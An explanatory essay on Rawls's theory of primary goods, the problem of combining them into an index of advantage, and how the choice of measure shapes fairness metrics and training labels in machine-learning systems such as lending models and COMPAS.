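# Rawls's Primary Goods, Income and Wealth, and the Measurement of Advantage in Machine Learning

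## What it means to measure advantage

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy about how a society should share benefits and burdens among its members. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) developed the best-known modern theory of it. His theory requires economic inequalities to benefit the people who are worst off, so to apply it, we need to know who those people are. That takes a measure of advantage, which is an account of what makes one person's position better than another's.

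The same problem arises in practice in machine learning, where software finds a pattern in past records and applies it to new cases. Banks, courts and public agencies use such software to help decide who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) describes how researchers turned to Rawls for ideas on making these systems fairer, but argues that the measures they use are much narrower than Rawls's own.

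### A measure and a rule

A principle of distribution has two parts. The measure is the kind of benefit or burden used to compare people's positions, and the rule is the pattern its distribution should follow. In the principle "everyone should have the same income", income is the measure and equality is the rule. Someone could accept the rule but reject the measure because they think equal political rights matter more than equal incomes, or keep the measure but replace equality with a decent minimum for everyone. Robeyns (2011), in *The Capability Approach*, takes this division from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and lists equality, sufficiency (a minimum that everyone should be above) and priority to the worst off as typical rules. Utilitarians favour maximising the total.

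Writers use different terms for the measure of advantage. Many philosophers call it a "metric", the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen writes of the "space" in which to compare people, and G. A. Cohen wrote of the "currency" of egalitarian justice. Thomas Pogge's essay *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* treats these as names for the same thing.

Most measures of advantage fall into three families. Welfare measures compare people by their happiness, or by how far they get what they want. Resource measures compare them by what they can possess or use. These range from narrow measures such as income to broad ones such as Rawls's *primary goods*, the social goods (rights and opportunities as well as money) that citizens need whatever their aims in life. Capability measures compare people's real opportunities to do or be something they have reason to value, such as getting around town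 or taking part in politics. Their defenders hold that people with equal goods can still have unequal opportunities. As Lundgard grants, people with more money are usually better off, so much of the dispute is over what income leaves out.

A measure of advantage is only one part of a theory of justice. Robeyns, borrowing from the philosopher Richard Arneson, compares the measure to one module of an engine. Two people who agree that capabilities are the right measure may still disagree about whether everyone should have equal capabilities or merely enough.

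### Rawls's two principles

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, a book that first appeared in 1971, imagines people choosing the basic terms of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their own class, talents or aims in life. He argues that they would choose two principles, which he went on rewording for thirty years. Gilabert (2015), in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, sets three versions side by side. The latest, from 2001, comes to this:

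- Each person has the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties, compatible with the same scheme for everyone else.
- Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. They must attach to positions open to everyone under *fair equality of opportunity*, and they must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. The condition about the least advantaged is the *difference principle*.

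The basic liberties are the rights to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, freedom of conscience and thought, freedom from assault and arbitrary arrest, and the right to hold personal property. They do not include private ownership of factories and other means of production. Fair equality of opportunity requires not only a ban on discrimination but also that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they come from. In practice, a rich family's child should not do better than an equally able poor one simply because the parents could pay for a better school.

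Rawls ranks these requirements in a strict order that he calls *lexical priority*, after the way a dictionary orders words. Every word beginning with *a* comes before every word beginning with *b*, and the second letter matters only among words that share the first. In the same way, the basic liberties come before fair opportunity, and fair opportunity comes before the difference principle, so no gain under a lower requirement can justify a loss under a higher one. A government could not take the vote away from a group to make the economy grow faster, even if the growth made that group richer. Rawls presents the ordering as an approximation for reasonably favourable conditions and concedes that it fails in some circumstances.

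The difference principle is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a society could arrange its economy in three ways, and that these invented figures give the life prospects of its worse-off and better-off halves:

| Arrangement | Worse-off half | Better-off half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Moderate | 14 | 25 | 39 |
| Steep | 12 | 60 | 72 |

The level arrangement is best under strict equality, and the steep one is best if the goal is the largest total. Under the difference principle, the moderate one is best, because it gives the worse-off half 14, the most they can have. Rawls illustrates the principle by comparing entrepreneurs with unskilled workers. The entrepreneurs' better prospects are just only if lowering them would make the workers even worse off, for instance because the economy would produce less.

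The figures in the table have no unit, so we still have to choose what they measure. Rawls would fill the columns with an *index* of primary goods, which combines people's amounts of several goods into a single ranking. If the columns held income instead, a different group might be the worse-off half. The choice of measure is easy to overlook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Rawls drew economists' attention to the rule of absolute priority for the worst off, but they took longer to notice that he meant it to apply to primary goods and not to utility, the economist's term for welfare. Research on inequality and poverty, according to the same entry, began by assuming a single given measure of advantage, traditionally income, and took up lists of several attributes only more recently, partly because data on living conditions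 had become available.

In one respect, the difference principle requires less of a measure of advantage than utilitarianism does. Rawls points out that it is enough to identify the worst-off group and tell which arrangement would serve it better, without adding one person's gains to another's losses or working out how far behind the group is. However, a mistake in identifying the group affects every later judgment.

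Rawls also limits his principles to the *basic structure*, a society's main political, legal and economic institutions taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* includes the constitution, the courts, the laws of property and contract, and the family among these institutions, but not religion, since societies can and do last without religious institutions. Rawls starts with the basic structure because its effects on people's lives are deep and begin at birth. He says that the principles do not cover distributing particular goods to particular, named people, and he warns that intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to designing a society. The principles therefore do not apply to a bank's choice between two loan applicants. A scoring system used in every welfare office in a country is a harder case, because it helps determine what whole groups can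 expect from a public institution, and Rawls admits that the boundaries of the basic structure are vague.

### From records to a decision

A lender building a machine-learning system starts with *data*, the records of past borrowers, such as their incomes, debts and years in work. For each borrower it also has a *training label*, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Here the label is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The model is a formula that uses many adjustable numbers to turn a borrower's record into a prediction.

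A *loss function* measures how bad each error is. One common choice is the square of the difference between label and prediction. If the model gives 0.9 for a borrower who repaid, the loss is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01; if it gives 0.9 for one who defaulted, the loss is (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81. Training means adjusting the numbers in the formula until the average loss over all the records is as small as the lender can make it.

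The trained model then gives each new applicant a *score*, say 0.72, which estimates their chance of repaying. To turn scores into decisions, the lender chooses a *threshold*, perhaps 0.7, and lends to applicants who score above it. A more cautious lender would use the same model with a higher threshold and turn more people away. Some systems don't allocate anything, such as the software that unlocks a phone when it recognises a face, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that allocation has produced the most literature.

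The training label matters most for measuring advantage, because training teaches the model to predict only what the label records. The label is often a *proxy*, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, but its records hold only new arrests or convictions, and the police do not detect every crime. Even a model that predicted those records perfectly would not predict the undetected crimes.

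### What a fairness metric is

A *fairness metric* is a statistic for comparing how a model treats different groups. *Equal accuracy*, for example, requires that the model be right equally often for each group. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey of the field, explains that statistical parity depends on how often each group receives the positive prediction, and equalized odds on each group's false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without a trait whom the model wrongly marks as having it, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the model wrongly marks as lacking it.

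The choice between such metrics became a public quarrel in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells it, the news site ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The defence of COMPAS was that a given score was equally predictive for both groups, a property known as predictive parity. Both findings held at once. An invented case shows how, for two groups of 100 people each:

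| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags as high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all predictions that are right | 70% | 88% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B. Computer scientists proved soon afterwards that when groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds unless its predictions are perfect.

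ProPublica and the tool's defenders shared a rule, equality between groups, but disagreed about the measure. This is hard to see when the phrase "fairness metric" is used for both parts at once. Lundgard therefore redescribes equal predictive accuracy as a distributive principle, with accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule, and warns that people who don't separate the two can end up taking either for granted.

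The rule for distributing advantage and the measure of advantage can be chosen separately. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time for each of two groups, and another is right 85% of the time for one group and 92% for the other. Equality favours the first model, while priority to the worst off favours the second, which is more accurate for both groups. The choice between these rules is separate from whether accuracy is the right thing to compare. There is reason to doubt that it is, because when a lender correctly predicts a default and refuses the loan, the prediction is accurate but the applicant gets nothing. Birhane (2026) observes in *Algorithmic Bias* that researchers most often study bias at the level of the model. The measure of advantage enters earlier, when the label is chosen.

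### One rule and two measures

Suppose a city housing office has one emergency grant to give, and its rule is to help the worst off first. Three people apply.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $12,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 |
| Savings | $80,000 | none | $5,000 |
| Choice of work | any employer | permit tied to one employer | any employer |
| Vote in city elections | yes | no | yes |

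If the office measures advantage by income, Ana is the worst off and gets the grant. If it keeps the same rule but counts all four lines of the table, the grant almost certainly goes to Ben. He is behind Carla on every line, so he ranks below her however the office weighs the lines. He is ahead of Ana only on income. To place Ana last, the office would have to hold that $4,000 a year outweighs $80,000 in savings, a free choice of employer and a vote combined.

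Rawls's principles do not determine who should get this grant, because they don't apply to dividing a particular good among known individuals. But the result depends just as much on the measure when the three columns represent social classes and the decision is about a tax system.

Suppose the office automates the choice by training a model on past applicants' records to predict income in the following year, then giving the grant to whoever has the lowest predicted income. Suppose too that the incomes in the table hold steady and that the model makes no errors for either citizens or migrants. Ana still gets the grant. Comparing errors between the groups cannot reveal a problem, because there are no errors to compare. Checking statistical parity might reveal that migrants receive few grants, but not whether migrants were worse off than the recipients. Before the office asks how accurate its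 model is, it therefore has to ask under what conditions ranking people by income gives the same order as ranking them by the fuller account of advantage that income stands for.

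## Rawls's list of primary goods

The fuller account of advantage in Rawls's theory is his list of primary goods, the social conditions and all-purpose means that people generally need to pursue their *conception of the good*. This is a person's view of what makes a life worth living, including their aims, their attachments to other people and any religious or philosophical beliefs behind them. Rawls, in *Social unity and primary goods*, an essay of 1982, sorts these goods into five kinds:

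1. the basic liberties
2. freedom to move and to choose one's work, with diverse opportunities to choose from
3. the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility
4. income and wealth
5. the social bases of self-respect

All five are social goods, because a society's main institutions either define them, as the law defines the right to vote, or regulate how much of them people get. Rawls contrasts them with natural primary goods such as health, vigour, intelligence and imagination. Institutions such as hospitals and schools affect natural goods but control them less directly, and Rawls leaves these goods out when comparing how well off people are. Two people with the same rights, opportunities and income therefore count as equally well off even if one is chronically ill. For simplicity, Rawls assumes that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal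 range, an assumption that Sen and others criticise.

### The first four kinds

Having a basic liberty means holding a legal position that public rules define and that courts and police uphold. A constitution that promises freedom of worship does little to protect worshippers if the police break up services. Money is no substitute for a basic liberty. A rich merchant whose government bans his religion lacks this good, while a cleaner on the minimum wage has it if she can worship, vote and speak as she likes. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a lecture published in 1982, Rawls explains why people behind the veil of ignorance would not give up liberty of conscience for the chance of something better. They do not know whether their faith is the majority's or a minority's. If they accepted less freedom for minorities in the hope of belonging to the majority, they would be gambling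 with convictions that believers do not regard as negotiable.

Freedom of movement and choice of occupation allow people to pursue different aims and to act on a change of mind. Rawls lists these freedoms against a background of diverse opportunities, which matters because the right to take any job means little in a town where only the mine is hiring. A person can have a high income and still lack these freedoms. An engineer whose government pays her very well but assigns her to a closed city and forbids her to resign has more money but less freedom than a new graduate with debts and no savings who can move anywhere and apply to hundreds of employers.

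The powers and prerogatives of office are what a post authorises its holder to do. A judge sentences offenders, a head teacher appoints staff, and a union official negotiates for the members. Everyone can have an equal right to compete for such posts, but only a few people can hold the powers that come with them. Rawls counts these powers as goods because they let people exercise their capacities for governing themselves and working with others. People can have authority without earning anything from it, as unpaid magistrates do, or have wealth without authority, as some lottery winners do.

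Income and wealth are all-purpose means with an exchange value, so people can exchange them for almost anything that is for sale. Income is what a person receives over a period, and wealth is what they own at a given moment. The two can differ, as they did for Ana, the housing applicant with a low income and $80,000 in savings. Rawls acknowledges that measures of income and wealth are not easy to devise, but says that once a society has one, anyone can in principle check where people stand. Income and wealth are also the only goods on the list with a ready-made unit, which makes them the easiest to record.

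### Self-respect and its social bases

Rawls calls self-respect perhaps the most important primary good. He added his account of it after David Diamond, who read his drafts, objected that he had ignored the importance of status. Rawls defines self-respect as a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in one's ability to carry it out. Without it, he writes, nothing may seem worth doing, or people lack the will to pursue what they value.

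Institutions cannot give people self-respect directly, because it is an attitude that some people lack in decent societies and others keep under persecution. Institutions can provide its *social bases*, the features of public life that people normally need to have a lively sense of their own worth, such as equal rights and the public recognition of those rights. Rawls later admitted that *A Theory of Justice* had blurred the distinction between the attitude and its bases, and his 1982 list includes only the bases. A prosperous family lacks this good if the law makes its ethnic group use separate schools and train carriages, while a poor tenant farmer has it, at least in large part, if he meets his landlord as an equal in court and at the polling station.

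Rawls argues that income should not be the basis of self-respect because relative income is in fixed supply. If status depended on being richer than others, one person could rise only if someone else fell, however much people cooperated. Equal liberties avoid this problem because a society can give all its citizens the same standing at once. People also need associates who value what they do, but it is normally enough for each person to belong to at least one group that appreciates their efforts, such as a choir, a trade or a church.

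This answer depends on a psychological claim, that people with equal rights will not mind very much about being poorer than others. Rawls concedes that this may not be completely true. If people's sense of worth depends partly on their income or position, he would allow the index to reflect the harm, so that more severe effects of envy lower the expectations of the less advantaged further. He calls this an unwelcome complication and leaves it to legislators, who would have more information. Penny (2015) tries to reconstruct this part of the theory in the thesis *Self-Respect in the Just Society*, and describes Rawls's treatment of self-respect as central to his account of justice but fragmented and opaque. Self-respect is also the hardest item on the list to measure.

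### From what people want to what citizens need

In 1971, Rawls introduced primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want. He held that people's plans of life differ, but nearly every plan goes better with more freedom, opportunity and money. People behind the veil of ignorance do not know their own aims, so they need another way to judge which principles would serve them. They can prefer the principles that secure them more primary goods. Rawls says he developed the notion to answer the philosopher Allan Gibbard's criticisms of an early draft.

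A claim about what all rational people want is open to counterexamples, such as a monk who has taken a vow of poverty and doesn't want wealth. Rawls came to see a serious weakness in *A Theory of Justice*, which left it unclear whether the list depended only on human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He later based the list on that ideal, in which citizens have two *moral powers*. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which means being able to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. On this account, primary goods are what people need to develop and use these powers as free and equal citizens over a complete life.

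The monk is no longer a counterexample, because although he may never want money, he could lose his faith, and he would then need both the legal right to leave the monastery and something to live on. A survey of people's aims could not settle the list either. Rawls remarks that everyone may share few aims, if any, and that those few might be of no use to a theory of justice.

Rawls revised his explanation of the measure in section 15 of *A Theory of Justice*. In the first edition, people agree to compare their situations by things they all "prefer more of", while in the revised edition they use things they "all normally need to carry out their plans". The older definition in terms of wants still appears earlier in the same section of the revised edition, and Rawls admits in its preface that his revisions fall short of the 1982 essay.

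The later justification also provides a test of what belongs on the list, which is whether people need it to develop the moral powers. Rawls includes a right to personal property among the basic liberties because people need some material basis for independence and self-respect, and they need both to develop those powers. He excludes a right to own factories privately and a right to an equal say in running them under social ownership, because he thinks neither is necessary for the moral powers. A society therefore has to decide between them later, in light of its own history and circumstances.

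Rawls's 1971 argument addressed anyone with a plan of life. His later argument has a firmer foundation, but it addresses only people who already think of citizens as free, equal and able to cooperate on fair terms. Rawls accepts that his measure will work only where people share this ideal, at least implicitly.

### What a person can expect

The difference principle compares people's *expectations*, which Rawls defines as the index of primary goods that a representative person in a given social position can look forward to over a whole life. A medical student may have less income this year than a warehouse worker of the same age, but her expectations are much higher.

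The *least advantaged* are the group with the lowest index of primary goods over a complete life. Rawls takes them to be the people who are born into that group and stay in it. Some people born into it will have a chance of rising, but he does not count that chance in the index because fair equality of opportunity already deals with social mobility.

### Why compare means and not satisfaction

Rawls's case for measuring advantage by primary goods begins with the fact that people in a free society hold conflicting conceptions of the good, often with no common scale for comparing them. He regards this disagreement as normal and thinks only the autocratic use of state power could remove it. An agreement about what is just, rather than a shared view of the good life, therefore has to hold such a society together.

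The next premise is that such an agreement needs a public standard. Citizens making claims on their institutions must be able to see what counts as an improvement in someone's position and check whether it has happened. Primary goods make this possible. For example, we can find out whether a country protects liberty of conscience by reading its laws and watching how officials apply them, without examining anyone's feelings. Rawls sees no prospect of a similar agreement on how to compare the happiness of people with different aims, let alone on how much those aims are worth.

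Rawls's third premise is that people's needs overlap enough for a standard that everyone can check to be useful. Someone saving for a pilgrimage and someone saving to open a bar have very different views of life, but both need the freedom to pursue them, a choice of work and some money.

Finally, Rawls holds that citizens are responsible for their own aims. He imagines one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If both have the same income, the second is less satisfied. A measure based on satisfaction would therefore rank her as worse off, and under a rule of priority to the worst off she could have a claim to some of the first person's money. Rawls finds this unfair. He argues that people are not "passive carriers of desires", and that those with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them over the years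 to what they could expect to afford. They should not have less to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline.

If all four premises hold, institutions should compare people's shares of primary goods and leave each person responsible for what they do with their share. Rawls calls this a division of responsibility. Society maintains equal liberties and fair opportunities and provides a fair share of the other goods, while individuals and associations adjust their aims to the means they can expect.

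The premise about responsibility is the easiest to doubt. It fits a taste for fine wine cultivated in adulthood much better than a craving that someone could not help acquiring. Rawls relies only on the claim that people have "some part" in forming their tastes and can revise them in light of what they can expect. But if someone cannot revise an aim, the argument gives no reason to hold them responsible for it.

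### The welfarist objection

*Welfarism*, as a view about measures, holds that people's resources and liberties matter only because of the welfare people get from them. A welfarist will therefore say that Rawls measures the wrong thing. Money and rights are valuable because of what people achieve with them, so if two people have the same goods and one gets far less out of life, it seems perverse to call them equally well off.

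Rawls considers this objection in section 15. He agrees that people find happiness in carrying out their plans, not in possessing the means. But he replies that justice does not "look behind" how people use their rights and opportunities in order to measure their satisfaction. Citizens can adjust their aims to their situation, and nobody has to compare the worth of those aims as long as they are compatible with justice. Using primary goods amounts to an agreement to compare people only by things they all need, which he thinks is the most feasible way to get an objective measure that reasonable people can accept.

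In the same section, Rawls says the real objection to utilitarianism concerns whether happiness is the right thing to maximise, rather than whether it can be measured. His 1982 essay makes this concern clearer. If most people in a country detest a minority religion, a measure based on satisfaction counts their distress at its services as a reason against allowing them, and the more they hate the religion, the stronger that reason becomes. Rawls holds that in matters of justice the strength of a desire is no reason to satisfy it, just as the strength of a conviction is no evidence that it is true.

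Venezia's *Bienes sociales primarios versus utilidad* (2007) gives a more careful version of the welfarist measure, defining welfare as the satisfaction of the preferences a person would have after thinking calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Venezia argues that Rawls's points about pluralism and responsibility favour this kind of measure over primary goods. Such a measure is compatible with pluralism because it values resources by their importance to each person's own conception of the good, so officials do not have to rank ways of life.

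That weakens the argument from disagreement, but it does little to meet the demand for public checking. A tax office can find out what someone earns, but it has no obvious way to find out what they would prefer under ideal conditions. Calm and well-informed people can also want to suppress a religion. And as Venezia notes, correcting preferences for errors does not solve the problem of *adaptive preferences*, where people want less because they have learned to expect less. Someone who has given up hoping for an education may be satisfied without one, but a count of primary goods would still show that they lack the opportunity.

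The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow raises a different challenge in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?* (2007). He argues that if a theory measures advantage by several kinds of means, departing from what it requires can generally raise every person's well-being. For an invented example, suppose a standard requires two workers to have equal pay and an equal say in running their firm. One cares little about her say and would give it up for an extra $3,000 a year, and the other would pay that much for it. Both would gain from the exchange, but it would violate the standard. Kaplow adds that this should worry people who value freedom, autonomy or consent as well as those who value welfare.

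Rawls had accepted a drawback of this sort. Gibbard had shown that, even when income is the only primary good that counts, the difference principle can conflict with the *Pareto principle*, which favours any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Rawls did not think this conflict serious, because the Pareto principle is subordinate in his theory. He treats the basic liberties as inalienable, so an agreement to give one up is void, however much both sides want it.

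This argument is persuasive for the vote, because a country where some citizens had sold their votes would no longer be a society of equal citizens, even if every seller was glad of the money. It is much less persuasive for the two workers, since neither would lose her standing as a citizen by trading pay for a say in the firm. To judge whether such a trade improves the position of the worst off, Rawls needs a way to weigh income against authority.

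## Combining several primary goods into one index

Weighing pay against a say in the firm is a small case of the *index problem*, the problem of ranking people who have different amounts of several goods. If one group can expect more money and another can expect more authority, a list of their primary goods does not show which group is worse off.

### Dominance and orderings

Suppose three social groups have equal liberties and fair opportunities, and differ only in the income and authority that their members can expect over a lifetime. The units are invented:

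| Group | Income | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 |

Group A might be well-paid technicians who have little say in how they work, and group C might be village postmasters who earn little but run their own offices.

One position *dominates* another if it has at least as much of every good and more of at least one. B has more income and more authority than C, so B dominates C and is better off however much each good matters. Neither A nor C dominates the other.

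Comparing people by dominance alone therefore gives a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A *complete ordering* ranks every pair, either as higher and lower or as tied. An unranked pair is not a tie, because if A tied with both B and C, then B and C would have to tie with each other, but B is above C. *The Indexing Problem Part One*, by the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, gives the example of a picnic. If everyone prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, switching to chocolate is an improvement, but if some prefer vanilla, we need to know more than who prefers what to judge the switch.

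Weights would complete the ordering. If income has weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and authority has weight 1 − *w*, each group's score is its income times *w* plus its authority times 1 − *w*. This comes to 2 + 8*w* for A, 5 + *w* for B and 4 + *w* for C. With equal weights, A scores 6, B 5.5 and C 4.5, so C is the worst off. A scores below C, and so becomes the worst off, when *w* is below 2/7, or about 0.29. B is never last, because its score is always one point higher than C's. A ranking by income alone puts C last and, like the single-number targets of machine learning, needs no weights.

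Adding scores in this way makes sense only if we can measure each good on an *interval scale*, where equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the good, even though the unit and zero point are arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Income has such a scale, but for authority we may know only the order, with B first, then C, then A. We could then just as well score A's authority as 1, C's as 9 and B's as 10. With equal weights, A would score 5.5 overall and C 7, which would make A the worst off although nothing about the groups had changed. Rashid (2017), in *John Rawls' Primary Goods Approach to Justice*, has the same doubt about rights and finds it hard to see how anyone could convert various rights into units.

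### Rawls's three simplifications

Rawls acknowledges the index problem in section 15 of *A Theory of Justice*, but thinks his theory makes it much easier, mainly because some of its principles have lexical priority over others. In a society that satisfies the higher-ranking principles, everyone has the same basic liberties and fair opportunities, so nobody has to weigh these against money. The goods that still vary are income, wealth and the powers that come with positions of authority.

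This is correct for goods that everyone has equally, because they cannot affect who is worst off, but it does not help when liberties are unequal. Rawls accepts that if a country assigns basic rights by sex or race, the resulting groups become further positions to consider, which makes the principles more complicated to apply. He also sets self-respect aside in section 15 "for simplicity", so more goods need weights than that section suggests.

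The priority of liberty also needs its own defence. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) read Rawls's main argument for this priority as an empirical claim that, once people reach a certain level of wealth, none of them would give up any liberty for more money. He left readers to decide how much to rely on this claim. Rawls later rewrote the start of the section Arrow had quoted, correcting what he called a serious mistake, and came to base the priority on what citizens need to exercise their moral powers. Arrow's criticism weakens that argument much less, because it does not require everyone to have the same preferences.

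Rawls next simplifies the problem by requiring weights only for the least advantaged group. For the other groups, it is enough to know that they are better off, which he thinks is often easy because they frequently have more of every good that varies. This test, known as dominance, works for B, which is above C under any weights. But we need weights to find out whether A or C is the bottom group, so we need them before we know whose weights to use, which Rashid calls circular.

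The circle disappears if the goods rise and fall together. If A had 8 units of authority, A would dominate B and B would dominate C, so C would be last under any weights. Rawls assumes that authority and income go together in general, which is also why he uses income to identify the least advantaged. Wolff complains that this assumes the problem away. Even if the assumption were true, part of the problem would remain, because knowing that group C is the worst off is not enough to decide which policy is better for it. In an example Wolff takes from critics of the welfare system, one policy raises the incomes of the poorest but makes them powerless clients of a bureaucracy, while another gives them more economic or political power but less income.

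Rawls proposes setting the weights by taking the standpoint of a representative member of the least advantaged group and asking which combination of goods it would be rational for that person to prefer. He admits that this relies on "intuitive estimates" and says we cannot avoid them entirely.

The three groups show that Rawls's method can have two answers or none. Suppose that members of A care mostly about authority and would give income a weight of 0.2, while members of C would weigh the two goods equally. If we assume that C is the worst off and use its weights, C does come last, with 4.5 against 6. If we instead assume that A is the worst off and use its weights, A comes last, with 3.6 against 4.2. Each assumption is therefore consistent with its own result. If the two groups swapped preferences, C's weights would put A last and A's weights would put C last, so neither assumption would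 hold.

Members of the same group also disagree with one another. In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey finds the proposal vague, though it seems to him to involve some kind of averaging. He discusses a dilemma Richard Arneson raised in 1990. If everyone's goods get the same weights, a person with unusual preferences can complain that officials are judging her position by someone else's idea of a good life. If her own preferences set the weights, the index seems to measure how well off people are by their own standards, which is close to the welfare measure that Rawls rejected.

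Rawls later based primary goods on citizens' needs rather than their wants, but section 15 still takes the weights from what a representative person would rationally prefer. These positions are consistent if the representative chooses purely as a citizen who wants to develop the two moral powers. That would rule out weights based on, for example, a taste for giving orders, but we still would not know how much income a unit of authority is worth.

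### The formal criticisms

Arrow's general objection was that, as long as there is more than one primary good, combining them is "in principle as difficult" as comparing people's welfare, the problem Rawls had hoped to avoid. This objection rests on the view, standard among economists at the time, that people's choices are our only evidence about their welfare. Choices show that someone prefers one thing to another, but not how much welfare they get from either, so we have no common scale on which to compare two people. Arrow saw the same difficulty in comparing a person who has more of one good with a person who has more of another.

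Arrow added that lengthening the list of primary goods makes them harder to combine into one index. A haemophiliac who needs treatment costing $4,000 a year is worse off than a healthy person with the same income. To recognise this, Rawls would have to add health to the list, and he would then need a rate of exchange between health and wealth. Shortening the list to one good would solve the problem, but Arrow pointed out that a utilitarian could do the same.

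Arrow did not prove his claim, and it is somewhat too strong. If we cannot compare welfare at all, we cannot rank any two people, but we can rank B above C from an inventory of their goods without weighting the goods. Arrow conceded that the difference principle needs a less demanding measure than utilitarianism does.

Later writers made the criticism more precise, including the economist Charles R. Plott in *Rawls's Theory of Justice: An Impossibility Result* (1978). An impossibility result proves that no method can meet several reasonable-looking conditions at once. The most famous is Arrow's own theorem about voting, which shows that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions unless one voter always gets their way. The index problem has a similar structure, because we want to combine a ranking of people by income with a ranking by authority.

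We can see how such results arise from A, B and C. Suppose that authority has no unit, so we can compare two groups only by which has more of each good, not by how much more. A has more income than C, and C has more authority than A. If we rank A above C, we must rank the group with more income higher in every conflict of this kind, even if it is only one dollar ahead and has almost no authority. If we rank C above A, we must rank the group with more authority higher in every such conflict. The only other option is to treat these conflicts as ties, but then A ties with both B and C, so B and C must tie even though B dominates C. We must therefore use the same good to settle every conflict.

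The economist Douglas Blair reached a related conclusion in 1988. He used social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine rankings, to work out which methods of combining several primary goods into an index are consistent with Rawls's analysis. He found that only very simple and unattractive methods are, and that in these some goods matter radically more than others. In a 2002 theorem (abstract on PhilArchive), the philosopher Christian List extended Arrow's framework to rankings with several dimensions and found a similar risk that one dimension will dominate the rest.

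Rawls ranks the basic liberties above goods such as income and authority, whatever the amounts, because he thinks people cannot be equal citizens without those liberties. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for always ranking either income or authority above the other.

A defender can reply by questioning the limits these arguments place on what we may use to build an index. If legislators agree on a scale for authority and a rate of exchange with income, a weighted sum respects dominance without letting one good decide everything, as the scores for A, B and C did. Choosing the scale and the rate involves a value judgment, but Rawls accepted that. In a passage from the 1982 essay, quoted by Fleurbaey, Rawls says the index is not meant to measure some psychological attribute accurately and calls it "a moral and practical problem". Wolff takes this as an admission of defeat, because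 Rawls had claimed in 1971 that his theory could replace moral judgments with judgments of rational prudence. That is a fair criticism of the 1971 claim, but it doesn't show that legislators could not agree on an index.

In his last book on the subject, Rawls leaves the index to legislators. Rashid argues that legislators know too much about their society to be impartial. But Rawls allows them only general facts about the economy and society at this stage, and those do not tell a legislator what she personally stands to gain. A more serious worry is that even perfectly impartial legislators may disagree about the weights, and Rawls gives them little guidance for settling the disagreement.

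### When dominance conflicts with people's preferences

Fleurbaey proves that dominance, seemingly the one indisputable part of the index problem, is incompatible with the principle that a person is better off in a position she prefers. That principle also looks hard to dispute. Fleurbaey credits Gibbard and others with finding earlier versions of the conflict.

An example needs only two people. Ulla gives income a weight of 0.8 and authority 0.2, while Victor's weights are the other way round. Writing each position as income followed by authority, we get four judgments:

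- Ulla with (6, 5) is better off than Victor with (5, 4), by dominance.
- Victor is better off with (5, 4) than with (10, 2), because he prefers it.
- Victor with (10, 2) is better off than Ulla with (9, 1), by dominance.
- Ulla is better off with (9, 1) than with (6, 5), because she prefers it.

Together, these four judgments imply that Ulla with (6, 5) is better off than Ulla with (6, 5), which is absurd. Leaving other pairs unranked would not help, since the contradiction uses only these four. Fleurbaey shows that we can keep both principles without restriction only if people agree completely about how to rank the positions. He also proves a version of this result for sets of opportunities.

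Rawls can avoid the conflict by giving up the principle about preferences, since he compares citizens by what they need. He may then have to count Victor as better off in a position that Victor would gladly leave. Fleurbaey quotes a 1993 remark by Rawls that the index problem is "known to be insoluble" unless citizens' plans require roughly the same kind of primary goods. This condition is much weaker than complete agreement, so it cannot remove the conflict for someone who wants to keep both principles.

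Others would rather keep the principle about preferences. The economist John Roemer suggested that an index could follow each person's own ranking of goods without measuring anyone's welfare, which would avoid both sides of Arneson's dilemma. In Fleurbaey's example, we choose a reference bundle of goods and ask what fraction of it each person would find as good as what they have. The person with the smallest fraction is the worst off. This method uses only people's preferences and doesn't require comparing their amounts of satisfaction.

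Suppose a member of A gives income a weight of 0.2 and a member of C weighs both goods equally. If the reference is 10 units of each good, the member of A has the equivalent of 36% of it and the member of C has 45%, so A is worse off. If the reference is 12 units of income and 4 of authority, the figures are 64% and 56%, so C is worse off. The method no longer needs a common set of weights, but who counts as worse off now depends on the choice of reference.

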